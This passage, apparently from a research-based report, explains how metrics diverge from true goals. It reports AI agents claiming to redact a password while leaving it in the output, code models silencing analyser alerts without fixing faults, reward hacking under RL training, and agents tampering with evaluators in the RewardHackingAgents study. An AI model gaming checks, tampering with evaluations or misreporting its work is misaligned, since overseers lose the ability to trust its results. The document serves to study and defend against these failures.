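AI agents can make a similar mistake when they remove secrets from a document. In a small self-published test, a developer gave agents 17 tasks in prepared folders and checked their commands and output for violations. The agents ran on two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In one task, the agent had to read a project's configuration files and write a summary of all the settings. One file held harmless settings. The other held access keys and the address of a database, written in a standard form that includes the login details:

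`postgres://admin:tulip@db.internal:5432/prod`

Here `admin` is the username and `tulip` stands in for the password used in the test. The developer designed the task so that an agent could write a complete and useful summary without revealing any secret.

Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it was redacting passwords and keys. Its summary listed the parts of the database address separately and replaced the password with a redaction note, but it also gave the full address with the password in it. The summary removed a secret key for Amazon's cloud service but kept the matching key ID. That leak is less serious because the ID works like a username and is of little use without the secret key. Sonnet 4 failed the task in the same way.

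A reviewer who counted unredacted password fields would have found none and passed the summary. As with command C, the password was still somewhere the count did not cover. The cause was different, though, because nobody had trained or instructed the agents to lower such a count. The case shows that an incomplete check can pass an unsafe document, but it is not evidence that optimisation caused the leak.

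Searching the summary for the password itself would have caught this failure, but such a search could miss a password that appears in another form. For example, Docker's `config.json` contains `Zm9vOnR1bGlw`, so a search for "tulip" would find nothing. Checks can also be too broad. The developer's first detector raised an alarm whenever an agent read a file containing secrets, even though the task required reading it, and had a reported false-positive rate of 93%. The developer then limited the detector to what the agents wrote or printed.

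The test is too small to show how often agents leak passwords. Sonnet 4.6 passed 14 of the 17 tasks and Sonnet 4 passed 13. Newer models may do better on this task.

### Password handling in AI-written code

A larger study looked at programs that AI tools had written. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 programming tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini and Amazon CodeWhisperer. This produced 567 pieces of Python code, which the researchers checked for 12 types of weakness. Two of the types concern credentials:

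| Weakness | Instances | Fewest from one tool | Most from one tool | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522) | 210 | 24 (Phind-70B) | 35 (Perplexity) | GPT-4o |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 82 | 0 (CodeWhisperer) | 24 (Gemini) | CodeQL |

Together they account for 292 of the 995 weaknesses found, or about 29%. One piece of code can contain several instances, so the figures do not show what share of the programs handled passwords badly.

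In most of the 210 cases, the program stored or compared passwords as plain text. A safer program stores a hash, a scrambled value calculated from the password that is hard to reverse. Many programs used hashes but left out the salt unless the task asked for it. A salt is random data that gives two users with the same password different hashes. Many also used SHA-256, a hash function so fast that an attacker can try huge numbers of guesses. Some displayed the password on screen as the user typed it. The hard-coded credentials included many secret keys for signing the cookies that keep website visitors logged in.

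One task asked for a page where a logged-in user could change an email address. Perplexity's code compared the typed password directly with the stored one, while CodeWhisperer's compared hashes. Both programs would let a user with the right password log in, so testing whether the login worked would not have revealed this difference.

These figures do not describe AI-written code in general, because the tasks came from a collection designed to invite particular weaknesses, the tools are older, and each tool wrote its code without seeing the rest of an application. The larger count also depends on GPT-4o, which checked the code for weaknesses, including code it had written itself. Morkonda and colleagues checked the detected weaknesses by hand and removed duplicates, but acknowledge that false alarms and missed cases may remain.

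They used GPT-4o because their main detector, CodeQL, missed many credential weaknesses. CodeQL is a static analyser, a program that searches source code for risky patterns without running it. It found 82 hard-coded credentials but none of the 210 insufficiently protected ones. In CodeWhisperer's code, CodeQL reported no credential weaknesses of either type, while GPT-4o flagged 31.

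## Security alerts that disappear from insecure code

A static analyser such as CodeQL can report only the patterns its rules describe. Many developers still treat fewer alerts as a sign of better security. Some also pass the alerts back to the language model that wrote the code so it can fix the causes.

### How an analyser finds a pattern

Bandit, an analyser for Python, converts a program into a syntax tree, which lists each import, assignment and function call, and compares these items with its rules. Semgrep, another analyser, uses rules that look like fragments of the code they match. When a rule matches, either analyser issues an alert with the line number, the name of the rule and a short explanation.

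For example, a Semgrep rule called `use-defused-xml` flags programs that use Python's standard tools for reading XML, a common file format. A malicious XML file can make these tools use up a computer's memory, so the rule recommends a safer replacement called defusedxml. The rule flags a program that accepts files from strangers, where the danger is real, but also one that reads only a settings file it created itself.

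Besides matching single lines, CodeQL follows data through a program, for example from a web form to a database query. All three tools take little effort to use, but their general rules usually cannot detect that a page is missing a password check it should have.

### How alerts reach the model

The usual feedback loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a program.
2. The analyser scans it.
3. A control program adds the alerts to the model's prompt and asks for a revised version.
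4. The loop repeats until no alerts remain or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The loop treats zero alerts as success, much as a user might stop changing a login command once its warning disappears. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) note that automatic alert-fixing tools are judged similarly, by whether a new scan is clean and the tests pass. They conclude that an alert's disappearance is weak evidence that the vulnerability was fixed.

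Developers can also use alerts as a penalty when training a model, or as a score when searching for better prompts.

### What the alert count adds up

Suppose that a collection of programs contains V real faults, and that the analyser catches a share r of them. The programs also contain C harmless places that could resemble a fault, and the analyser raises a false alarm at a share f of these. If each place produces at most one alert, then

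alerts = V × r + C × f.

If the code has 40 faults and 200 harmless places, an analyser that flags half of the faults (r = 0.5) and a tenth of the harmless places (f = 0.1) issues 20 correct alerts and 20 false ones, for a total of 40. The table shows how this total can change.

| Situation | Faults (V) | r | f | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Developers repair half the faults | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 |
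| Developers repair every fault | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Nobody repairs anything, but r and f halve | 40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 |

A count of 20 can therefore mean that the developers have repaired every fault or none. Halving r and f also removes more alerts than repairing half the faults does.

Both rates depend on how the code is written, so they can fall even if the analyser stays the same. If a model replaces unsafe code that a rule recognises with unsafe code that the rule misses, r falls. If the model rewrites harmless code so that it no longer resembles a fault, f falls. A model can also lower the number of alerts by leaving out a feature, since there is then less code that could trigger one.

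The example assumes a more accurate analyser than CodeQL proved to be in one study. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL on code whose security could be checked by running it. The study found an r of 0.34 and an f of 0.18, though it counted test cases instead of places in the code. At those rates, the 40 faults and 200 harmless places would produce about 50 alerts, of which 36 would be false.

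### An experiment with a separate measure of security

Testing whether fewer alerts mean safer programs requires a measure of security independent of the analyser. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used such measures on three sets of Python programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Measure of security | Alerts from the analysers |
|---|---|---|---|
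| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model judges the code | On most programs |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | Rare |
| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running server | The most common one contradicts the task |

RiskyPy probably favours feedback from analysers. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) kept a task only if a small model could write a working solution and Bandit or Semgrep found a fault in another model's solution. They acknowledge that this may bias the collection towards faults that the two analysers detect.

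Three models wrote the programs: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is substantially larger than the other two. Lunghi and colleagues compared each model's unguided programs with those it wrote under several strategies:

- **Comment** runs Semgrep after each line. When an alert appears, it deletes the code back to an earlier comment, inserts a note about the problem and lets the model continue.
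- **Steering** also runs Semgrep after each line, but it deletes the flagged line and everything after it. It then adds the alert and a recommended remedy to the prompt, and tells the model to ignore the remedy if it conflicts with the task.
- **FDSP** waits for a complete program, shows the model Bandit's report and asks it to propose and apply repairs. The researchers also tested a version that uses Semgrep.
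- **PromSec** uses Bandit's results to choose between rewritten versions, but never shows the report to the model.
- **Self-Refine** uses no analyser. The model criticises and revises its own program, which shows how much revision alone can achieve.

The main measure was the share of programs that were both functional, meaning that they did what the task required, and secure.

The RiskyPy judge, GPT-5.1, is the least certain of the security measures. Two software engineers labelled 50 programs and agreed on 66% of them, compared with about 47% expected by chance. The judge's labels matched theirs on 28 of the 33 programs they agreed on. Le and colleagues report that three other models that judged source code on a different benchmark were right only 60% to 67% of the time. But Lunghi and colleagues did not use their judge to guide the models, so the models had no opportunity to adapt to its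 mistakes.

### Fewer alerts, but rarely more security

On RiskyPy, four methods (Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP) significantly raised the share of functional programs without alerts for all three models. The judge's assessments showed a significant gain in functional and secure programs in only two of these 12 comparisons, both for DeepSeek. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

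| Strategy | Qwen 14B: no alerts | Qwen 14B: secure | Qwen 72B: no alerts | Qwen 72B: secure | DeepSeek: no alerts | DeepSeek: secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 | 0.0 | +28.8 | +0.5 | +12.3 | −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 | −2.7 | +25.1 | −4.1 | +47.0 | +11.9 |
| FDSP | +27.4 | −4.1 | +27.9 | −4.1 | +43.8 | +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 | −4.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 | +48.4 | +9.1 |

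PromSec is not one of the 12 comparisons. It lowered both shares for every model.

Real gains that failed to reach significance are unlikely to explain most of the difference, although such misses are more likely with only 73 tasks and a judge that makes mistakes. In the ten comparisons without a significant gain, the share of programs that were both functional and secure fell seven times, stayed the same once and rose twice.

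The results for Qwen 14B under FDSP with Semgrep show how the two measures can move apart:

| Programs out of 73 | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 53 | 34 |
| Functional, no alerts | 13 | 34 |
| Functional and secure | 23 | 20 |

After guidance, every functional program was free of alerts, but the judge considered 14 of the 34 insecure. Another 19 programs had stopped working.

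Lunghi and colleagues suggest that guidance can sometimes make vulnerabilities less visible without fixing them. False alarms offer a more ordinary explanation for much of the gap. Without guidance, DeepSeek wrote 211 functional programs in three runs through RiskyPy. The judge classified 96 as insecure and 115 as secure, and the analysers flagged 90 of the insecure programs and 99 of the secure ones. Rewriting just those 99 secure programs to remove their alerts would have made no program safer, but it would have raised the alert-free share by 45 points, nearly as much as the 47-point rise from steering.

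### What happened to individual alerts

Lunghi and colleagues therefore looked at what happened each time a Semgrep rule interrupted a model under Steering. Each case in their analysis pairs one program with one rule. They compared the finished program with the one that the same model had written for the same task without guidance, and put each case in one of five categories:

- **Solved:** the rule no longer matches, and the program is functional and secure.
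- **Silenced:** the rule no longer matches and the program is functional, but it is still insecure.
- **Broke:** the program was functional without guidance but is not functional with it.
- **Did nothing:** the rule still matches, or the program was already secure without guidance.
- **Already broken:** the program was not functional even without guidance.

| Outcome | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
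|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1 | 15 | 64 |
| Silenced | 9 | 20 | 28 |
| Broke | 24 | 51 | 32 |
| Did nothing | 60 | 204 | 220 |
| Already broken | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 106 | 320 | 354 |

Silenced alerts make up 57 of the 780 cases, or about 7%. Both Qwen models silenced more alerts than they solved, while DeepSeek solved more than twice as many as it silenced.

The rule `use-defused-xml` accounts for 34 of the 57 silenced alerts. The rule against `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, accounts for 8. Another 5 come from a rule about pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. Rules about web addresses and shell commands account for 4 each. The remaining 2 come from a rule against `exec`, which resembles `eval`.

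These figures are upper limits on how often the flagged fault survived, because the judge assessed the whole program. If a model repaired the flagged fault but left a different one, the case still counts as silenced. This probably happened often with `use-defused-xml`, since switching to defusedxml fixes the danger the rule describes but can leave other faults, such as an unsafe database query. For the same reason, the solved cases are a lower limit on how many flagged faults the models repaired.

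The number of broken programs looks too low because Lunghi and colleagues apply the categories in a fixed order, with "did nothing" first. A secure program that stopped working under guidance therefore counts as "did nothing". On BaxBench, Steering reduced the number of functional programs from DeepSeek by about 45 over three runs, which is more than the 32 "broke" cases recorded for DeepSeek on all three benchmarks together.

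The models' success depended on the kind of repair. Replacing the XML reader usually means changing a few lines, and for this rule both DeepSeek and Qwen 72B solved more cases than they broke. Removing `eval` from a calculator program may mean writing a new way to interpret formulas. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 `eval` cases and broke none, whereas Qwen 72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Qwen 14B did no better, and using a larger Qwen model did not help with this kind of repair.

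### Faults that no rule describes

On SecEvalPlus, the models had few alerts to respond to. Depending on the model, between 62% and 87% of the functional programs failed at least one security test, but the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. For DeepSeek, they flagged 9 of 215.

Many SecEvalPlus tasks tend to lead to faults with no recognisable pattern in the code. In the formula, r is about 0.04 for DeepSeek, so 100 insecure programs would produce about four correct alerts. Even a model that responded perfectly to every alert would leave more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged.

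No strategy significantly increased the share of programs on SecEvalPlus that were both functional and secure. The alert count could not have shown this because it was already close to zero, with Semgrep flagging between 2.9% and 5.0% of all programs generated without guidance.

The two analysers missed between 6% and 20% of the functional but insecure programs on RiskyPy, even though Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had used the same analysers to choose its tasks.

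### The server that nobody could reach

BaxBench tests web servers, programs that answer requests over a network. Each server runs in an isolated environment called a container, and the tests and attacks come from outside it. The task therefore requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0, an address that lets it accept connections from any network the container is attached to.

A Semgrep rule flags this setting. The warning is useful for a server that only its own machine should reach, but it conflicts with the task on BaxBench. A model that follows the warning typically changes the setting to a loopback address, which accepts connections only from inside the same container. The functional tests and the attacks then both fail because they cannot reach the server.

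Lunghi and colleagues found 83 cases in which the rule interrupted Steering and the unguided program had worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of them, although the prompt told them to prioritize the task. Two of the three models never kept it.

Under Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that the attacks compromised fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share of functional servers also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both functional and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The result was more extreme under FDSP, where none of the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek's servers but only 2.4% of the servers worked.

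This is like the shut-off water supply in the bucket example. The attacks were separate from the analyser, but their results were still misleading on their own. The combined measure revealed the problem because an unreachable server cannot count as functional. Outside a benchmark, the fault could go unnoticed for longer, since a developer testing the server from the same machine can still connect to it.

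The models did not follow every warning. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program to fetch a web address it receives while running, and another Semgrep rule flags this. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore such alerts did not work reliably.

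### Where guidance helped

Static analysis did help DeepSeek on RiskyPy. Based on the judge's verdicts rather than the alert count, steering raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share of secure programs rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, which outweighed a fall in functional programs from 96.3% to 82.2%.

The analyser's contribution to this gain is less clear. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without one, so revision alone may achieve a similar result. Steering also gives the model a recommended fix, which another language model wrote in advance for each rule. With Comment, which passes on only Semgrep's own message, DeepSeek's share of functional and secure programs fell to 45.7%, although the fall was not significant. The fixes may therefore have contributed more than the alerts, but Steering and Comment also differ in how much code they delete and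 where they put the message.

Steering's clearest advantage is that it generates less text than FDSP or Self-Refine. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek produced 1.7 times as much text with Steering as without guidance, compared with 9.8 times with FDSP, which reached 66.2%, and 18.3 times with Self-Refine.

Le and colleagues provide further favourable evidence from CWEval, a set of 119 programming tasks. They gave GPT-5.4-mini feedback over five rounds and hid the benchmark's functional and security tests from it. With feedback from CodeQL, the share of programs that CodeQL classed as secure rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share that passed the hidden tests rose by 6.7. These gains are small, about six and eight programs, but CodeQL's results did not overstate the improvement. When a language model judged the source code instead, its ratings showed a 16-point improvement in security, while the hidden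 tests showed no gain.

### Training a model on analyser results

Training applies more optimisation pressure than a few rounds of repair. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, on 655 programming tasks. Half the reward came from unit tests, which check whether a program works. In one setting, the other half came from REAL, an existing method that uses a static analyser.

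The smaller model's reward kept rising during training, but its results eventually declined on 164 separate tasks where hidden tests checked both function and security. By the end, 38.8% of its programs were both functional and secure. A second model started from the same weights but got its security reward from FALCON, Le and colleagues' method, which attacks the running program and checks the outcome. For that model, the figure was 49.3%.

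Le and colleagues regard the decline as consistent with over-optimisation of the reward. The model may also have overfitted to the 655 training tasks, which it went through 50 times. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because training with FALCON used the same tasks and the same number of repetitions. The analyser's results were still useful, since training with a reward that combined REAL and FALCON reached 57.3%, better than with either alone.

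The hidden tests were essential to this result. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) penalises a model during training for serious Bandit findings and also measures security mainly by counting programs without Bandit findings. A model that learned to avoid triggering Bandit's rules without writing safer code would score well in both training and evaluation.

### SecureForge

SecureForge leaves the model's weights alone and looks for a better system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, describe a process with three stages:

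1. A language model writes ordinary programming tasks based on MITRE's examples of common weaknesses, and the researchers keep those for which the tested model's code triggers Semgrep.
2. A program repeatedly rewords these tasks and favours versions that often lead to alerts. This produces about 80,000 tasks.
3. An optimiser tries out system prompts on these tasks. Semgrep scores each output +1 or −1, and a language model uses the reported faults to revise the prompt.

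Simply asking for secure code is not enough, at least by Semgrep's standards. Semgrep flagged 23% of the programs even when the researchers asked for secure code and named the relevant weaknesses. An alert does not establish that a program is insecure, although Einstein and colleagues call these verifiable vulnerabilities. On RiskyPy, the judge in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment rated between 39% and 52% of the flagged functional programs secure.

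The optimised prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48% on 250 tasks that the optimiser had not seen. On another 203 tasks, taken from real conversations between developers and coding agents, the share of programs that passed their unit tests and had no reported weakness rose by up to 13.5%.

Semgrep guided the search for the prompts and also produced all of these security results. The results on new tasks show that the prompts work beyond the examples used to create them, but do not show that Semgrep classified the code correctly, because a model that had only learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep flags would avoid them on new tasks too.

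The unit tests are the only check that does not depend on Semgrep. A language model wrote them and was told to test whether the code works, not whether it is secure. Pass rates stayed about the same or improved, so, unlike on BaxBench, the fall in alerts did not come from large numbers of broken programs. The tests do not show how much of the 48% fall came from repaired faults, fewer false alarms or faults that Semgrep no longer detects.

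Some of the improvement is probably real. The optimiser's feedback included the weaknesses Semgrep had found, and a model told to avoid a dangerous function will often choose a safer one. Code injection and missing authentication were exceptions to the general fall in Semgrep alerts. Einstein and colleagues suspect the prompts encouraged the model to concentrate on passing the unit tests in ways that made code injection more likely. They think authentication requires wider design decisions than a single file can show.

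Scanning the same programs with a second analyser would help, but less so if the two analysers share rules. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues used Semgrep, which they describe as an independent check, to scan code that two small models had repaired in response to Bandit's alerts. After the repairs, the share of programs that passed Semgrep's scan rose from about a third to about 80%. But Lunghi and colleagues point out that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks. When Semgrep guided DeepSeek on RiskyPy through Steering, the share of programs that Semgrep flagged fell from 90.0% to 31.1%, and so did the share that Bandit flagged.

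## Checking a metric against an independent measurement

Bandit was a weak test of code guided by Semgrep, because the two analysers share rules. A stronger test is an independent check, which measures the true objective and is not used in the optimisation.

### The procedure

The comparison has five steps:

1. Write down the true objective and what would count as missing it.
2. Choose a check that shares neither the metric's data nor its blind spots.
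3. Keep the check out of the optimisation, so that no training, selection or revision responds to its results.
4. Measure both the metric and the objective before and after the optimisation.
5. Confirm that the system still does its job.

The login command misses its goal if it leaves a readable copy of the password anywhere on the machine. To check this without relying on Docker's warnings, a developer can create a test account with a distinctive password and log in while a second user records the process list. The developer then searches the shell history, the logs and Docker's configuration file for the password, both as typed and in base64. Running this test on the old and new commands shows whether the change removed an exposure or only moved it. The developer also has to confirm that the login succeeded, because a failed login might leave no trace of the password either.

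Evaluators should write down the objective before seeing any results, so that nobody can later claim, as the Texarkana contractors did, that a better score was the agreed goal.

The measurement before optimisation provides a baseline, which the published tests of the Immunization Success Rate lacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes such a baseline in its definition of reward hacking. Under that definition, the proxy correlates with the true reward under the system's original behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

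Two measurements can still miss a decline. In Gans's example with three outputs, true quality rises to a peak and then starts to fall, but at first it remains above its starting level. Someone who measured only at the start and during this early decline would record an improvement, and the result would not be reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. If the optimisation is long, evaluators should also measure at intermediate points.

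### Reading the result

Each case falls into one of four cells. The examples use login commands A to D, with a credential store configured, and the constructed badge case.

| | Objective achieved | Objective missed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric improved | Real success: foo switches from A to D, and both the warning and the exposures disappear | False success: foo switches from A to C, and the warning disappears but the password stays in the history |
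| Metric did not improve | Overlooked success: the protection keeps the badge out of the picture, but PSNR stays high | Visible failure: foo switches from A to B, and the warning and one exposure remain |

The metric cannot distinguish a real success from a false one, so an independent measurement is needed to tell them apart. Real successes that the metric misses also matter, because a developer who trusts the metric may discard a change that works.

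Some results are too uncertain to classify. On RiskyPy, for example, security rose significantly in only 2 of the 12 comparisons, but that does not prove that the other ten were all false successes.

High overall agreement between the metric and the check can hide a high rate of false successes. Suppose the metric classifies 120 of 200 cases as successes, and the check shows that 80 are real and 40 are false. Of the 80 cases classified as failures, 70 are real failures and 10 are missed successes. The metric and the check agree on 150 of the 200 cases, or 75%. But a third of the reported successes are false, and that figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the next one.

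### How many cases to check by hand

People can rarely check every success that a metric counts, so they need to know how large a sample to take. If 5% or more of the counted successes are really failures, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If a reviewer checks 59 random cases and finds no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 5% at 95% confidence.

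To rule out a failure rate of p, the sample needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

cases, rounded up, and none of them may fail.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, or 5.1% for 59 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

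One failure in 59 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 8%. A reviewer who wants to allow for one failure and still keep the limit below 5% needs to plan for 93 cases from the start. Adding cases after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

To estimate how often the metric's successes are false, the sample must come from the cases scored as successes. Checking flagged programs shows how many alerts are false alarms, but it cannot reveal a silenced alert. Sampling from all cases is inefficient. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs have no alerts and that 40 of those 100 are insecure. A random sample of 59 from all 1,000 would include only about six programs without alerts, too few to estimate the 40% rate well.

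When false successes are common, a small sample can expose them. With Qwen 14B under FDSP and Semgrep, 34 working programs had no alerts, but the judge considered 14 of them insecure. A reviewer who agreed with the judge and checked five of the 34 at random would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one insecure program.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the reviewer recognises every failure. Fifty-nine slight variations of one program are closer to one independent case than to 59. If the reviewer notices only four out of five failures, a clean sample of 59 rules out a true failure rate above about 6%, rather than 5%. Even a 5% failure rate may be far too high for the purpose. If a company stores 10,000 passwords, a clean sample of 59 is compatible with several hundred being exposed.

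### Keeping the check in reserve

Optimising for a good check can destroy its value. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows why with a hypothetical example. Developers want an aligned AI model, roughly one that has the aims they intended, but only 10% of their training ideas produce such a model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

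Suppose a developer trains models without using the test, discards each one that fails and keeps the first that passes. Of every 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. The model the developer keeps therefore has a 9 in 18, or 50%, chance of being aligned.

Now suppose they penalize the model during training for failing the test, and a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass. Almost every model will then pass, and the probability that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%. The 50% follows from the stated numbers, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave, as the post notes.

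Holding the test back helps less when starting conditions are worse. If only 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passed would have a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter also doubted that the training ideas would succeed or fail independently, since most of them may work in some worlds and none in others.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that holding a test back is not always the better choice. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

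odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training on the test usually lowers the ratio in brackets, but it may raise the odds before the test. For example, if training on the test made 60% of models aligned and made the test useless, developers would have a 60% chance of an aligned model, which is better than 50%.

The reply is right that neither policy is always better. But in the 60% example, the developers would no longer have a test to determine whether the share was 60% or 10%. Developers who have two good checks can train on one and keep the other to measure the result. With only one, they must choose between training on it, which may produce a better system, and keeping it to measure how good the system is.

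### Tracking both measures over time

Comparing a metric with an independent measurement at regular intervals can show when the two diverge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rubric Dropout* while training language models to answer medical and science questions. Each training question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

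Every 20 training steps, the model also answered questions from a separate benchmark. Both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for these checks. On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%.

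The difference between the judges at any one time proves little, because one may simply be stricter. The change over time is more informative. Suppose that the stronger judge's score is always q + b, where q is the true quality and b is a constant bias. Between an early time and a late one, the score changes by

(q_late + b) − (q_early + b) = q_late − q_early.

A constant bias cancels out, so it cannot make the score fall while quality rises. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that changes with the style of the answers could, so they examined the answers themselves. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to the science questions reached the length limit. This makes a real decline in quality the more likely explanation.

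### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, reduce this kind of comparison to two numbers. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on three surface features: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. For monitoring only, they also recorded a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

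The rolling correlation, which they call the Goodhart Divergence Metric (GDM), is

GDM_t = corr(proxy reward, true reward) over the most recent W answers.

They used a window W of 128 and expected a value near 1 for a healthy reward. A value near zero means that answers in the window with a high proxy reward are no more likely to be correct than those with a low one.

The regret gap measures how much the proxy has gained without a matching gain in the true reward:

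RG_t = [P(t) − P(0)] − α × [T(t) − T(0)],

where P and T are the smoothed proxy and true rewards. The constant α converts one scale to the other. It equals the covariance of P and T divided by the variance of T, both calculated over the first tenth of training, when the two rewards are assumed to move together. If α is 2, the proxy has risen by 1.5 and the true reward has risen by 0.2, the gap is 1.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1.

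During training, the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation also stayed near zero, ending at −0.020. The regret gap tended to rise, at times coming close to 2, and ended at 1.097. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

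Both numbers thus gave a warning in this experiment, a single training run, but each can mislead.

A correlation calculated within each group of answers doesn't reflect changes in the average between groups. Suppose three early answers have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and identical true rewards. Three later answers have proxy rewards of 11, 12 and 13 and true rewards of −9, −8 and −7. The correlation is 1 in both groups, although the average true reward has fallen from 2 to −8. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found a similar pattern in simulated environments, where reward hacking occurred despite a strong positive correlation between proxy and true rewards. Only one of the four environments showed a negative correlation.

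A correlation near zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from a poor metric or a degraded one. Sahoo and Shenk chose a reward that had nothing to do with correctness, so their metric was poor from the start and training had little connection to break. With 128 independent answers, two unrelated rewards typically show a correlation of about 0.09 in either direction by chance, so the final −0.020 is indistinguishable from zero.

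The regret gap depends on the proxy and the goal moving together at the start of training, which they probably did not do in this experiment. Between steps 15 and 45, within the first tenth of training (about 48 of 476 steps), accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3% while the proxy rose. If the two rewards move in opposite directions during calibration, α is negative, and any later fall in the true reward makes the gap smaller. A positive gap doesn't prove damage either, because a model that added citations but got the same questions right as before would also have one.

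A more basic problem was the definition of the true reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. Before training, 50% of the responses were right, about 40% were wrong and 10% gave no answer, for an average of 0.10. After training, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about 0.04. The true reward therefore hardly changed, even though accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The objective should have counted a missing answer as a failure. If a missing answer had scored −1, like a wrong one, the average would have fallen from 0 to −0.86.

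The results also show why evaluators need to confirm that the system still does its job. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. An evaluator who left out unanswered questions would have reported an improvement, although the second figure is based on only about 35 answers. The length limit may have cut off the missing answers, so the model may not have learned to avoid answering. The reward favoured long responses, the instructions put the answer at the end, and most responses reached the limit.

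### Comparing a reported score with a trusted reference

If the risk is tampering, it is enough to recalculate the same metric somewhere the system under test cannot alter. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this approach on AI agents that had to improve machine learning programs. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying small pictures and judging the sentiment of short texts. The agents ran on two small open models. The researchers compared the score reported at the end of each run with a trusted reference score and logged which files the agent had changed or read.

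The researchers asked the agents to improve the metric and didn't suggest interfering with the evaluation, but the agents tried to tamper with it in about half of the runs. Half of the runs ended with a compromised result when the evaluation was open to changes, and none did when the researchers locked the evaluator so that the official score came only from their own untouched copy.

That zero is largely a result of the design, because locking the evaluator makes the reported score the same as the reference score. Attempts at tampering may still occur, but they have no effect. In separate tests with scripted attacks, locking the evaluator did not prevent access to the hidden test data, and restricting access to the data did not protect the evaluator. Stopping every attack required both defences.

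Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by roughly 25–31%. In control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the full set of defences added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and trusted calculations that active agents trigger.

The control runs also show that a mismatch does not prove tampering. When the evaluator was unlocked, the reported and reference scores differed in 7 of 120 control runs for one model and 4 of 120 for the other. The researchers classed a mismatch as inconclusive unless their logs contained evidence of interference.

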